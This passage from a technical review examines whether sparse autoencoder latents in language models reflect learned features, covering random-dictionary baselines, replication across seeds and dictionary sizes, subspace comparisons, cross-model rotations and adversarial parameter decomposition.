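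Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 comparisons per measure to test whether the fully trained SAEs were better. The difference was statistically significant in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing with one latent and 20 for editing. Many of the exceptions involved the soft-frozen decoder. Excluding that decoder's comparisons, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 19 of 24 on probing and 20 of 24 on editing. The remaining comparisons don't show that the versions perform equally well, because with only three training runs per version, the tests could easily miss a real difference.

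The measures are also imprecise. Chanin repeated standard tests on the same SAE with different random seeds and found more noise than researchers usually assume. The most reliable measure in that audit, a form of sparse probing, still distinguished poorly between variants of a single SAE design. Similar scores for a trained and a frozen dictionary can therefore mean that the two are equally good or that the test is too imprecise to tell them apart. Either way, a high score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

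### How far a soft-frozen vector can move

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to a fully trained SAE, so the argument against standard metrics depends largely on how random the decoder's vectors are. A cosine of 0.8 with the starting direction is a large adjustment in a space with thousands of dimensions, although Korznikov and colleagues treat it as a very limited one. The following derivation, which is not in their study, shows why the adjustment is large.

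Take any direction v that a latent might need to match. By the same estimate as for the planted features, the nearest of 73,728 random vectors in 2,304 dimensions has a cosine of c ≈ 0.10 with v, slightly more than the typical value of 0.09. A frozen decoder can therefore contain only a very poor match for v. A soft-frozen vector can turn towards v until its cosine with its starting direction falls to τ. The angle between the starting direction and v is arccos c, and the vector can turn by arccos τ, so the best cosine it can reach is

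cos(arccos c − arccos τ) = τc + √(1 − τ²)·√(1 − c²).

For τ = 0.8, this gives 0.8 · 0.10 + 0.6 · 0.995 ≈ 0.68 for the nearest vector. Even a vector that starts out perpendicular to v (c = 0) can reach 0.6, so almost every latent in the dictionary could move that close to a useful direction of its own.

The final vector is the sum of two perpendicular parts, a random part along its starting direction and a learned part. If the vector has length 1 and its cosine with the start is 0.8, the random part has length 0.8 and the learned part has length 0.6, which is three-quarters as long. The learned parts can all point in useful directions, while the random parts of different latents mostly point in unrelated directions and partly cancel when many latents are active.

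Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits on BatchTopK SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The table combines their scores with the cosines from the formula. All the restricted SAEs start from uniform random vectors.

| Lowest permitted cosine with the start | Best reachable cosine with a chosen direction | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0.10 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
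| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit (fully trained) | 1.00 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that probing and editing scores change little between limits of 0.80 and 0.95, and take this as a sign that the metrics are insensitive to what the decoder has learned. The first row suggests that the editing score may instead be sensitive to learned directions but need only an approximate match. Most of the improvement in editing over a frozen decoder appears as soon as the vectors can move at all, and even the strictest limit lets them reach a cosine four times the chance level. Probing shows no such pattern, as expected for a test that doesn't use the decoder vectors directly.

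They show geometrically that the chance of a given direction lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any of the 73,728 starting vectors is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out a soft-frozen vector that matches the direction exactly, but not one that reaches a cosine of 0.68 with it. For comparison, fully trained SAEs with 20 active latents had average best cosines of only 0.31–0.64 with the planted features of the synthetic benchmark.

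The formula shows only what a vector could reach, not whether training moves the vectors towards the model's features. Comparing the learned parts with the decoder vectors of a fully trained SAE would test this directly. Korznikov and colleagues suspect instead that SAEs learn lazily, by making small adjustments to random vectors that already suffice. In one training run of a normal JumpReLU SAE, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most decoder vectors were still close to where they started. The researchers don't claim to have confirmed this mechanism, and vectors that keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points can still learn a great deal.

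### Chance and information in random directions

Korznikov and colleagues attribute the good probing results of frozen dictionaries to chance correlations. But testing on held-out examples removes only chance matches, not the real information that a random direction carries about a concept.

A small calculation, again not from the study, shows how much. Suppose that refusals and other responses form two equally large groups in activation space. Their averages are 10 standard deviations apart, and the activations within each group vary equally in all directions. A classifier that uses the line between the averages is then almost never wrong. Along a random direction with cosine c to that line, the averages are only 10c standard deviations apart, and the best cut-off between them gives an accuracy of

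Φ(10c / 2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A typical random direction in 2,304 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.02 and an accuracy of 54%. The best of 73,728 has a cosine of about 0.09 and an accuracy of 67%, and it would do equally well on new data.

This is close to the 64% that the frozen encoder reached on the benchmark's concepts, although real activations are less regular. They vary far more in some directions than in others, so random projections pick up broad differences, such as the language of a text, better than subtle ones. A frozen latent that detects a concept at 64% shows that the model's activations contain information about the concept, but not that the model has a unit for it, because the latent's direction was set at random.

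The distinction also matters for groups of latents. In the RAVEL test, a learned mask can select any number of latents to transfer from one prompt to another. Many poor directions can together cover a subspace that none of them matches alone. Korznikov and colleagues considered whether SAEs might learn features collectively in this way and compared probes that use five latents. The fully trained SAE beat the best frozen version by 3–8% in every setting. This difference is consistent, though they regard it as small, and it doesn't support a label on any one latent.

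### Does a component describe the data or the model?

The structure in a model's activations comes from both its input text and its learned processing. Critics of SAEs argue that a dictionary can accurately describe the structure of the text and still miss the variables the model uses in its computation.

Suppose a model reduces every request to two numbers, the danger of helping and the apparent authority of the user, and refuses when danger exceeds authority by a certain amount. In ordinary text, each familiar type of request, such as strangers asking for explosives or nurses asking about overdoses, occupies a small region of the plane formed by the two numbers, so a large SAE might give each type its own latent. A label such as "nurse asks about an overdose" could be sensitive and specific, and steering with the latent would affect refusals because it would change the two numbers. But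 the later layers would not process nurses' questions as a distinct category. A researcher could test this by setting the numbers to a combination that no familiar type of request produces. If refusals still followed the difference between danger and authority, the two numbers would describe the computation better than the latents do.

Defenders of SAEs reply that language models differ from this example because they perform many tasks. Any one passage involves only a few of these tasks, so variables such as danger and authority are sparse, meaning that they are inactive on most text. A dictionary of limited size also has too few latents to give each combination of variables its own, which favours more general latents. Concepts that capture regularities in text help to predict the next token, so training should lead a model to learn many of the same clusters that an SAE would find. On this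 view, a description in human terms can be useful even when the model divides the same information differently.

The random-model experiments partly support the critics. They show that an SAE can return well-labelled latents when the model has learned nothing, so a good label is not enough to show that a latent represents a learned concept. The experiments leave open whether the latents of trained models are of the same kind, but the differences in entropy and Jacobians suggest that many are not. Heap and colleagues add that a random network still performs a simple computation when it preserves the sparse structure of its input, and that an SAE may describe this computation correctly. A latent for "papers" in a random model would then accurately describe the activations, but not anything learned in training.

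Both studies limit their conclusions to the metrics. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs capture nothing beyond what a random model contains. The abstract of the February 2026 preprint by Korznikov and colleagues concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms", but the abstract for the ICML conference says only that current metrics are insufficient to certify meaningful features. The latest version also states that the findings are not a verdict against SAEs as a whole. It recommends training all three frozen versions alongside any new design and reading the gap on each metric separately, without a single pass or fail.

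An untrained model is a particularly useful comparison for behaviours. It can't refuse anything, because its output is incoherent, but it can process transcripts in which another model refuses. An SAE trained on its activations may well have a latent for the word "sorry". If the untrained model's best latent detects refusals in those transcripts almost as well as the trained model's "refusal" latent, the "refusal" latent is probably responding to the wording of the text. If the untrained model's latent does much worse, the "refusal" latent depends on something the trained model has learned, though that could be the topic or the harmfulness of the request.

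An SAE with a frozen random decoder can also serve as a baseline for interventions. Researchers could train one on the same layer of Phi-3 Mini where O'Brien and colleagues found latent 22373, then repeat their search among the random decoder vectors. If the best of these changed refusals as much for the same loss of accuracy on other tasks, the original result would be no evidence that the direction of latent 22373 is special. This test compares the best latent from each dictionary. The published studies mostly compare averages over 100 or 200 randomly chosen latents, which can hide a few that are much better than any in the baseline.

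## Replication across training runs, dictionary sizes and models

Researchers can test how much an SAE's latents depend on chance by retraining it on the same model and texts, changing only the random seed that sets its starting vectors. If one run on Phi-3 Mini produces latent 22373 and the next produces nothing like it, the difference can't come from Phi-3 Mini, so the latent is a weak candidate for one of the model's own units.

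A latent that fails to reappear in a new run may still match a real feature, because training can miss real features, especially rare ones. Suppose latents for real features reappear in 90% of new runs and artefacts in 20%. A failure to reappear then multiplies the odds that the latent matches a real feature by 0.1/0.8 = 1/8, and a reappearance by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. Nobody knows the true percentages, and some artefacts reappear every time, as the mixed directions that PCA returns can.

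### Matching latents between two runs

Latents have no fixed order, so a researcher first has to match the latents in one run to those in the other. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity. They matched the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors separately, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same counterpart and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

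Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the same 8 billion tokens of Pythia-160M's activations in the same order, shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Most latents had either a close counterpart or a poor one, with few in between. The share of latents without a counterpart fell only slowly as more runs were added. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

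A good label doesn't show that a latent will reappear in another training run. Paulo and Belrose found that latents shared by more runs had better detection scores on average, but many unshared latents also scored well. One unshared latent, whose label described definite articles and other common words in legal language, scored 0.91. Its counterpart in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.27 with it, and a label that described punctuation and short connecting words.

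The overlap was lower for SAEs with more latents or more of them active at once, and higher after longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity.

Agreement between SAEs is evidence of replication only if they started from different random vectors. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, began from the same seed. This may explain why other researchers could match its latents across neighbouring layers. The soft-frozen decoders of Korznikov and colleagues suggest how large this effect could be. If two decoder vectors each keep a cosine of 0.8 with the same starting vector, and their learned parts are unrelated, their cosine with each other is 0.8² = 0.64. If the learned parts have a cosine of just 0.17, the total rises to 0.70, which is enough for a match.

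### How often a latent comes back

A single comparison gives only a yes or no for each latent. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the activations of GPT-2's layer 7, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. They took one SAE as the anchor and counted, for each of its latents i, how many of the other 95 contained a decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7. If that number is Xᵢ, the estimated probability of reappearance is

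p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / 95.

They call a latent stable if p̂ᵢ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% unstable. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia-160M, because the models differ and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder vectors.

Checking one latent takes far fewer runs. If a latent reappears in all five of five new runs, its probability of reappearing is at least 55%, with 95% confidence. If it reappears in none, the probability is at most 45%, with the same confidence.

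Stable latents had better labels, achieving a perfect detection score about 4.5 times as often as unstable ones. The labels also differed in content, even among latents with scores above 0.7. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the labels for unstable latents and 32% of those for stable ones. A typical unstable latent responded to words that begin with "wr", and a typical stable one to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose.

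Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable and unstable latents matter by setting random groups of each to zero. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because the unstable ones were active less than half as often (on 0.18% of tokens versus 0.44%). Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions.

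Unstable latents may still help with reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues built a new dictionary from the latents that reappeared most often across runs, then trained it briefly. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, but some of its latents had moved towards directions that reappear less often. The researchers think this suggests that such directions can be useful, but the evidence is indirect because they didn't test whether the shift itself improved the reconstruction.

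The same procedure distinguished a trained model from a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents was much lower in the random model, although many of its latents still had high detection scores. Reappearance therefore provides information that the detection scores did not.

The share of stable latents also depends on the SAE design, as these results for GPT-2 show.

| SAE | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
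|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should make agreement between runs a standard requirement, partly because it would let them reuse labels instead of writing new ones for every SAE. They measure it by the average absolute cosine under the best one-to-one matching π of m latents,

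PW-MCC = (1/m) · max_π Σᵢ |dᵢ · d′_π(i)| / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖d′_π(i)‖).

TopK SAEs reached an average similarity of 0.80 on language-model activations, which Song and colleagues present as evidence that high consistency is achievable. This is compatible with the low shares of matching latents that Paulo and Belrose found. If half of the latents matched at 0.98 and the other half at 0.62, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass the 0.7 cut-off. The average also uses the absolute value of each similarity, so it counts a direction and its opposite as a match, which is too lenient for latents that are only ever positive.

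Song and colleagues favour TopK, although the L1 penalty gave more stable latents in both other studies. Part of their evidence is from artificial data with a dictionary of the right size, where TopK's latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the planted features, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE's. The L1 SAEs on GPT-2 were more stable but explained less variance, and they could be learning the same merged features in every run, so stability alone can't show which design is better.

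### Similar scores from different dictionaries

When Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%, so too little training does not seem to explain all of them.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million (the full run). The SAEs trained on less data often scored close to the full run on standard tests. For one ReLU SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 5 million tokens gave an average label score of 0.703 and a RAVEL score of 0.657, compared with 0.712 and 0.641 for 500 million. The latents were much less alike. The table shows how many latents had a counterpart in the full run, based on Paulo and Belrose's matching procedure. The first number in each cell is for BatchTopK and the second for ReLU.

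| Training tokens | Encoder and decoder give the same counterpart | Both cosines are also above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% / 76.2% | 2.2% / 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% / 83.1% | 16.9% / 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% / 85.3% | 28.9% / 47.3% |

Being paired in both matchings is weak evidence that two latents represent the same thing. In one such pair, with an average cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the small run's label was about medical topics and the full run's was about mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a cosine similarity above 0.8, both labels described comparative adjectives and adverbs.

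These SAEs were trained on different amounts of data, so the figures don't measure the effect of the seed. They may also overstate the agreement. In two of the three example pairs of latents that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same position number in both SAEs. That would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random vectors, in which case part of the agreement comes from the shared starting point.

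Two dictionaries can have nearly equal average scores even when only 2% of their latents match closely, so an SAE's benchmark score is no evidence that another training run would produce the same "refusal" latent.

### Different axes for the same plane

A latent can also fail to match because the new run has described the same part of activation space with other axes. Suppose one run returns perpendicular unit vectors e₁ and e₂, which people label "refusal" and "harmful request". A second run returns

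b₁ = (e₁ + e₂)/√2  and  b₂ = (e₁ − e₂)/√2.

The new axes are 45 degrees from the old ones, so the cosine between a latent in one run and a latent in the other is at most 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. People might label b₁ "refusing a harmful request" and b₂ "refusing a harmless one". Yet both pairs span the same plane, so if activations can be negative, each pair can reconstruct everything the other can.

With a cosine cut-off of 0.7, b₁ counts as a match for e₁, even though the two need different labels. In three dimensions, an axis from one run can have a cosine of 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 with each of the three axes from another run. This is below the cut-off, so the latent counts as missing even though the subspace is unchanged.

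Principal angles compare the subspaces directly. For subspaces U and V, the first principal angle θ₁ is the smallest angle between any vector in U and any vector in V:

cos θ₁ = max u · v, over unit vectors u in U and v in V.

The second is the smallest angle between vectors that are also perpendicular to the first pair, and so on until one subspace has no dimensions left. To compute the angles, a researcher puts perpendicular unit vectors that span U into the columns of a matrix A, does the same for V with B, and takes the singular values of AᵀB, which are the cosines. In the example,

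AᵀB = (1/√2) · [1 1; 1 −1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Both singular values are 1, so both angles are zero and the planes coincide. If the second run had returned e₁ and an unrelated perpendicular direction e₃, the angles would be 0 and 90 degrees.

The principal angles need a baseline, because large subspaces overlap by chance. For two random k-dimensional subspaces of an n-dimensional space, the average squared cosine of these angles is k/n. In the smallest GPT-2, whose activations have 768 dimensions, this average is 0.003 for two planes and 0.63 for two 480-dimensional subspaces. In the second case, at least 480 + 480 − 768 = 192 of the angles are zero.

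Gerasimov and colleagues used a related measure on their unstable latents. They took the directions that best summarise one run's unstable decoder vectors and found that these explain nearly as much of the variance among another run's unstable vectors as among the first run's. They conclude that the seed often changes the axes within a shared region of activation space rather than the region itself.

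A real feature can fail to reappear when training is repeated. In an artificial example with 100 features planted in 32 dimensions, 20 of the features were confined to a single plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in almost every run.

The region in GPT-2 is much larger than a plane, however. The effective rank of the unstable latents, a measure of how many dimensions they use, was 59–65% of the full space, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Some of this gap is expected, because there are about five times as many stable latents. A subspace with more than half of all dimensions is far too big to label. The result is a good reason to look for small groups of latents that share a subspace across runs, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove every unstable latent belongs to such a group.

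### Splitting, absorption and canonical units

Changing the dictionary size alters the latents more systematically than changing the seed. One such change is splitting, as when the "scientist" latent gives way to latents for individual scientists. Suppose that the general latent lies along a unit vector c and that each of n narrower latents has the form (c + sᵢ)/√2, where the specific parts sᵢ have length 1 and are perpendicular to c and to one another. The general latent's cosine with every one of them is 0.71. Its cosine with the closest direction in their joint span is

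√(n / (n + 1)),

which is 0.95 for ten latents. By comparison, the ten best of 65,536 random directions in Gemma-2-2B's activation space would together reach only about 0.3. The angle between a latent and the span of a group can therefore distinguish a latent that has split from one that has disappeared.

Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent remains. In an example that Paulo and Belrose take from earlier work, one latent is for words that start with the letter L and another is for "lion". If the two have perpendicular directions c and s of length 1, "lion" should activate both, with a total strength of 2. But a single latent along c + s reconstructs the same activation with a strength of only √2. This lowers an L1 penalty, and in a TopK SAE frees a place for another latent. Training therefore favours a "lion" latent that includes the letter, and a letter latent that stays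 inactive on "lion".

The sensitivity of a behaviour label can depend heavily on dictionary size, which the analyst chooses. If refusals fall equally into ten topics and three of these have their own latents, a general "refusal" latent may be active on only 70% of refusals. A larger dictionary with separate latents for six topics could reduce this to 40%, although the model is the same and every text that activates the latent is still a refusal.

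Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption explains most of the differences between seeds. Longer training tends to increase absorption, but it made their runs agree more. They also found no absorption in their own SAEs, though they note the available test may not suit the part of the model they studied.

Some researchers hoped that SAEs would find canonical units, which Song and colleagues describe as unique, complete and atomic, meaning that they don't break down into smaller ones. In 2025, Leask and colleagues argued that SAE latents are not canonical. Gerasimov and colleagues report that Leask's team showed that latents vary with dictionary size and that latents from different dictionaries can be merged. Leask's team also trained a second SAE, called a "meta-SAE", on the latents of the first. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) report in *Identifying Intervenable and Interpretable Features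 via Orthogonality Regularization* that the meta-SAE could rebuild the latents from a smaller set, which suggests that the original latents are not atomic.

This result limits the unit claim more than the other claims. A "scientist" latent in a small dictionary and an "Einstein" latent in a large one can both have accurate labels, but neither is the only correct way to divide the activations. Paulo and Belrose therefore regard an SAE as a useful way to divide activation space, not a list of the features the model uses. Song and colleagues reply that much of the inconsistency is avoidable, and that runs have to agree before anyone can ask whether the units are complete or atomic.

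### Concepts on curved surfaces

Another reply is that researchers were wrong to look for single directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts with a range of values, such as age, temperature, colour and the days of the week. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for each concept lie along a curve or curved surface, which they call a manifold, with similar values close together. The shape also affects the model's behaviour. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the corresponding answers changed smoothly.

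An SAE can represent such a surface in two ways. It can use a few latents whose span contains the whole surface, and keep the same ones active for every value. Bhalla and colleagues say that a group S of latents captures a manifold M with precision ε if

‖x − Σᵢ∈S fᵢ(x) dᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every x on M,

with no more latents in S than a fixed limit for that manifold. The other way is tiling, where each latent is active only on one stretch of the surface. One run might have latents for people in their twenties and thirties, and another for people aged 15–25 and 25–35. The latents would have different labels, but both sets could describe age equally well. Bhalla and colleagues argue that unstable dictionaries can arise naturally in this way.

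Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that SAEs do this well. In practice, they found that SAEs mix the two methods, which they call dilution. Many redundant latents are active at once, and only some are specific to a range of values. On artificial manifolds, SAEs captured the surfaces best with about four latents active, and allowing more led to dilution. They also describe the word "manifold" as partly a convention and partly a hope, because nobody has shown that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

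Tiling can't explain every failed match. In a simple case, evenly spaced latents tile a circle in a plane, and each points to the middle of its own arc. With three latents per run, a latent from the second run can be up to 60 degrees from the nearest one in the first, a cosine of 0.5. With six, the maximum is 30 degrees, a cosine of about 0.87. Finer tiling of a circle therefore improves the match. Best cosines far below 0.7 would need a very coarse tiling, a surface that curves through more dimensions, or another explanation.

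Evidence from GPT-2 also limits how much tiling can explain. The unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found mostly respond to fragments of words, not to values on a scale, and removing them does little harm. If they were tiles of concepts that the model relies on, one would expect more damage, unless the remaining tiles compensated.

Without a further test, the tiling explanation could excuse any failure to replicate. These results would separate valid alternative tilings from plain failure:

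- In each run, a method that doesn't use the concept's values or the other run's latents finds a small group of latents. Bhalla and colleagues offer one, which looks for latents that are active together, or avoid being active together, more than chance predicts.
- The groups from the two runs span nearly the same subspace, with principal angles much smaller than those between random groups of latents of the same size.
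- On new texts where the concept's value is known, each group covers the full range without gaps, and its activations predict the value equally well.
- Moving an activation along the surface with either group changes the model's output in the same gradual way.

If runs fail these tests, the simplest conclusion is that at least one of them has not recovered the concept. If they pass, disagreement between individual latents is no longer evidence against the group, though it is still evidence against the latents' individual labels.

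### When a subspace should carry the label

The results of replication determine what a label such as "refusal" should name.

| What new runs and dictionary sizes show | What the label should name |
|---|---|
| Nearly the same direction returns each time, with a cosine well above 0.7 | The direction |
| Directions differ, but a small group spans the same subspace each time | The subspace |
| Narrower latents replace a general one, and their span contains its direction | The group of latents, with the dictionary size stated |
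| Neither the direction nor a small group returns | Only a latent in that one SAE |

A label on a subspace needs its own tests. Interventions should change the part of the activation inside the whole subspace and have a similar effect in every run. The label also has to describe the whole subspace. The plane spanned by e₁ and e₂ represents both refusal and the harmfulness of the request, so "refusal" would be too narrow a label for it.

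Evidence from outside the SAE, such as the labelled prompts of Zhao and colleagues, can still identify a direction within such a plane. Researchers could then label that direction "refusal", even if no SAE run returns it.

### Agreement between models up to a rotation

To compare latents across separately trained models, researchers first need to estimate the rotation between the models' internal axes. If the rows of A and B are the two models' centred activations on the same tokens, the orthogonal Procrustes method finds the matrix R that minimises

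‖AR − B‖², subject to RᵀR = I.

The solution is R = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of AᵀB.

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, an unreviewed single-author preprint, McCann (2026) applied this method to nine versions of Pythia-70M trained from different seeds. An SAE trained on one version usually failed on the others, and from the third layer on, its reconstructions were worse than a constant guess. With one rotation for each pair of models, the SAE explained 85–99% of the variance. The rotations looked random, which suggests that each model's axes are arbitrary.

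Individual latents transferred less well than the reconstruction. McCann compared each latent's activations on the two models for the same texts. The average correlation was 0.01–0.08 before the rotation and 0.25–0.44 after it, depending on the layer. Even after the rotation, only 15–51% of latents had a correlation above 0.5. An SAE can therefore reconstruct another model's activations well while many of its latents activate on different tokens.

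McCann also found that, even without a rotation, the decoder vectors of SAEs trained on different models had average best cosines of 0.91–0.93. If the models' axes were unrelated, chance would produce only about 0.18 for a dictionary of 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions. The SAEs may have started from the same random vectors and stayed close to them, which would explain both the matching decoders and the failed reconstructions. This is a conjecture, but if it is correct, the high cosines are not evidence of shared features.

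*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026), also a preprint, provides broader evidence from 45 language and vision models. It compares directions defined by their effect on the output, not SAE latents. For each word, Murphy and Brostow estimated the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They then fitted a rotation between two language models' directions on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others.

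The test compared the side effects of steering: pushing a model towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely, and by more than it does "carburetor". Across 56 pairings of language models from different families, the side effects of a rotated direction had a rank correlation with those of the receiving model's own direction of 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in late layers. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.85 and 0.78, so the rotation achieved about 92% of the best linear map's correlation. With the words shuffled, the correlation was zero or below.

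Rotations work so well partly because these models rescale each activation to a standard length before passing it to a layer. Murphy and Brostow show that the only linear changes of coordinates that preserve such a model's function are essentially rotations combined with a uniform change of scale. This gives the angles within each model a definite meaning, but two models won't necessarily have the same angles. Murphy and Brostow suggest that the angles become similar because both models learn the same relations between concepts, but they have not yet tested this.

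The agreement is only approximate. A rotated direction from a language model had 23% of the effect of an image classifier's own direction, and transfer the other way reached 20%. The tests also used single words, while a behaviour such as refusal can be worded in many ways. The study supports using rotations to compare models, but it doesn't show that the models' refusal directions correspond.

Researchers could test whether a "refusal" latent carries over to a second model by fitting the rotation between the models on ordinary texts without refusals, so that the fit can't create the match. They would then rotate the latent's encoder and decoder vectors into the second model and measure whether it is active on that model's refusals and whether steering with it changes them. The baseline would be a rotation fitted to mismatched texts. If the rotated latent did no better than this baseline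 but a rotated group of latents beat it, the two models would share a subspace for the behaviour but not the single direction.

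## Directions in parameter space

Most of the evidence so far concerns activations, which pass through a model while it runs. Other methods are used to look for components in parameter space, where a direction is a part of the weights or a change to them. Parameter decomposition splits the weight matrices of a trained model. Gradient atoms are weight changes that groups of training documents would produce. Susceptibilities measure how parts of a model respond to small shifts in the training data. A label such as "refusal" means something different in each case and needs different evidence.

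### How adversarial parameter decomposition works

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), published by Braun and colleagues in 2025, gives each component a value for every weight in the model, so storing one component takes as much memory as storing the model. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), from the same year, instead uses rank-one subcomponents of single matrices. It tests which subcomponents an input needs by removing random amounts of the others. Local loss landscape decomposition (L3D), also published in 2025, uses gradients rather than removals to find directions. In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which builds on SPD but also searches for the removals that do the most damage.

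For every subcomponent at every token position, a separate network predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that removing the subcomponent should not affect the model's output, and 1 means that the model needs all of it. To check these predictions, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask m, which can be any number from g to 1, and runs the model with the matrix

W′ = Σᵢ mᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ + m_Δ Δ,  where Δ = W − Σᵢ uᵢvᵢᵀ.

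Δ is the part of the original matrix that the subcomponents leave out. Its causal importance is 0 by definition, so its mask can take any value from 0 to 1.

The output should stay the same under every permitted combination of masks. This is a stricter test than checking that the output stays the same when all the unimportant subcomponents are removed at once. If two subcomponents push the output equally far in opposite directions, removing only one changes the output, even though removing both does not, so VPD should count both as important.

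Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

- **Random masks:** the KL divergence between the original output and the output with random masks. This is 0 when both give every possible next token the same probability.
- **Adversarial masks:** the same divergence, with masks chosen by gradient ascent to make it as large as possible.
- **Importance:** the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, averaged over token positions, where p is a positive constant.
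- **Frequency:** the same sum, with each gᵖ multiplied by log₂(1 + N), where N is the total of gᵖ for that subcomponent over the whole batch of text.
- **Remainder:** the size of Δ.

The frequency term discourages combining several mechanisms in one subcomponent. Suppose that two mechanisms are each needed at 100 positions in a batch, with no overlap, and that a single rank-one matrix could hold both. The importance term is 200 whether or not they share a subcomponent. The frequency term is 200 · log₂ 201 ≈ 1,530 if they share one and 2 · 100 · log₂ 101 ≈ 1,332 if they are separate, so separating them gives a smaller penalty.

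### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to 24 weight matrices in their 67-million-parameter model, allowing up to 38,912 subcomponents. Of these, 9,972 were live, meaning that their average importance exceeded one millionth. An average of 205 were important at each token position.

The table shows how well the model predicts text when it runs on the subcomponents without Δ. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The last column shows how much of its training the original model needed to reach the same loss.

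| Subcomponents in use | Validation loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, unmasked | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The subcomponents together are therefore an accurate copy of the model, but using only those selected for each token makes the predictions worse. The cross-entropy loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, which means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls by about a fifth. Some of what the importance network marks as unnecessary does affect the predictions.

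The adversarial test shows this more clearly. It can change only what the importance network scores as fully or partly removable, so a perfect decomposition of the strictest kind would show no divergence. After 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, the divergence was 0.83. It rose to 1.35 after 40 steps, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. For comparison, setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of 67.2.

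Bushnaq and colleagues describe the decomposition as somewhat robust to searches of about 20 steps and not at all robust to searches of 160 or more. They argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable, but this leaves the analyst to decide how strong the test should be. The claim that the model "doesn't need" a subcomponent for some behaviour holds for random removals and weak searches, but may be false for stronger searches.

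### When a subcomponent responds and when it matters

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the interpretability of their subcomponents with that of transcoders, sparse networks that approximate how a layer turns its input into its output. They used an intruder test like that of Paulo and Belrose, with causal importance in place of activation strength. When they ignored importance values below 0.1, the subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, and better than transcoders trained on the model's final output. Including the small values lowered the scores drastically. Ignoring them is reasonable because it barely changes the loss (2.95 instead of 2.94), but the good result then applies only to the clearer cases of importance.

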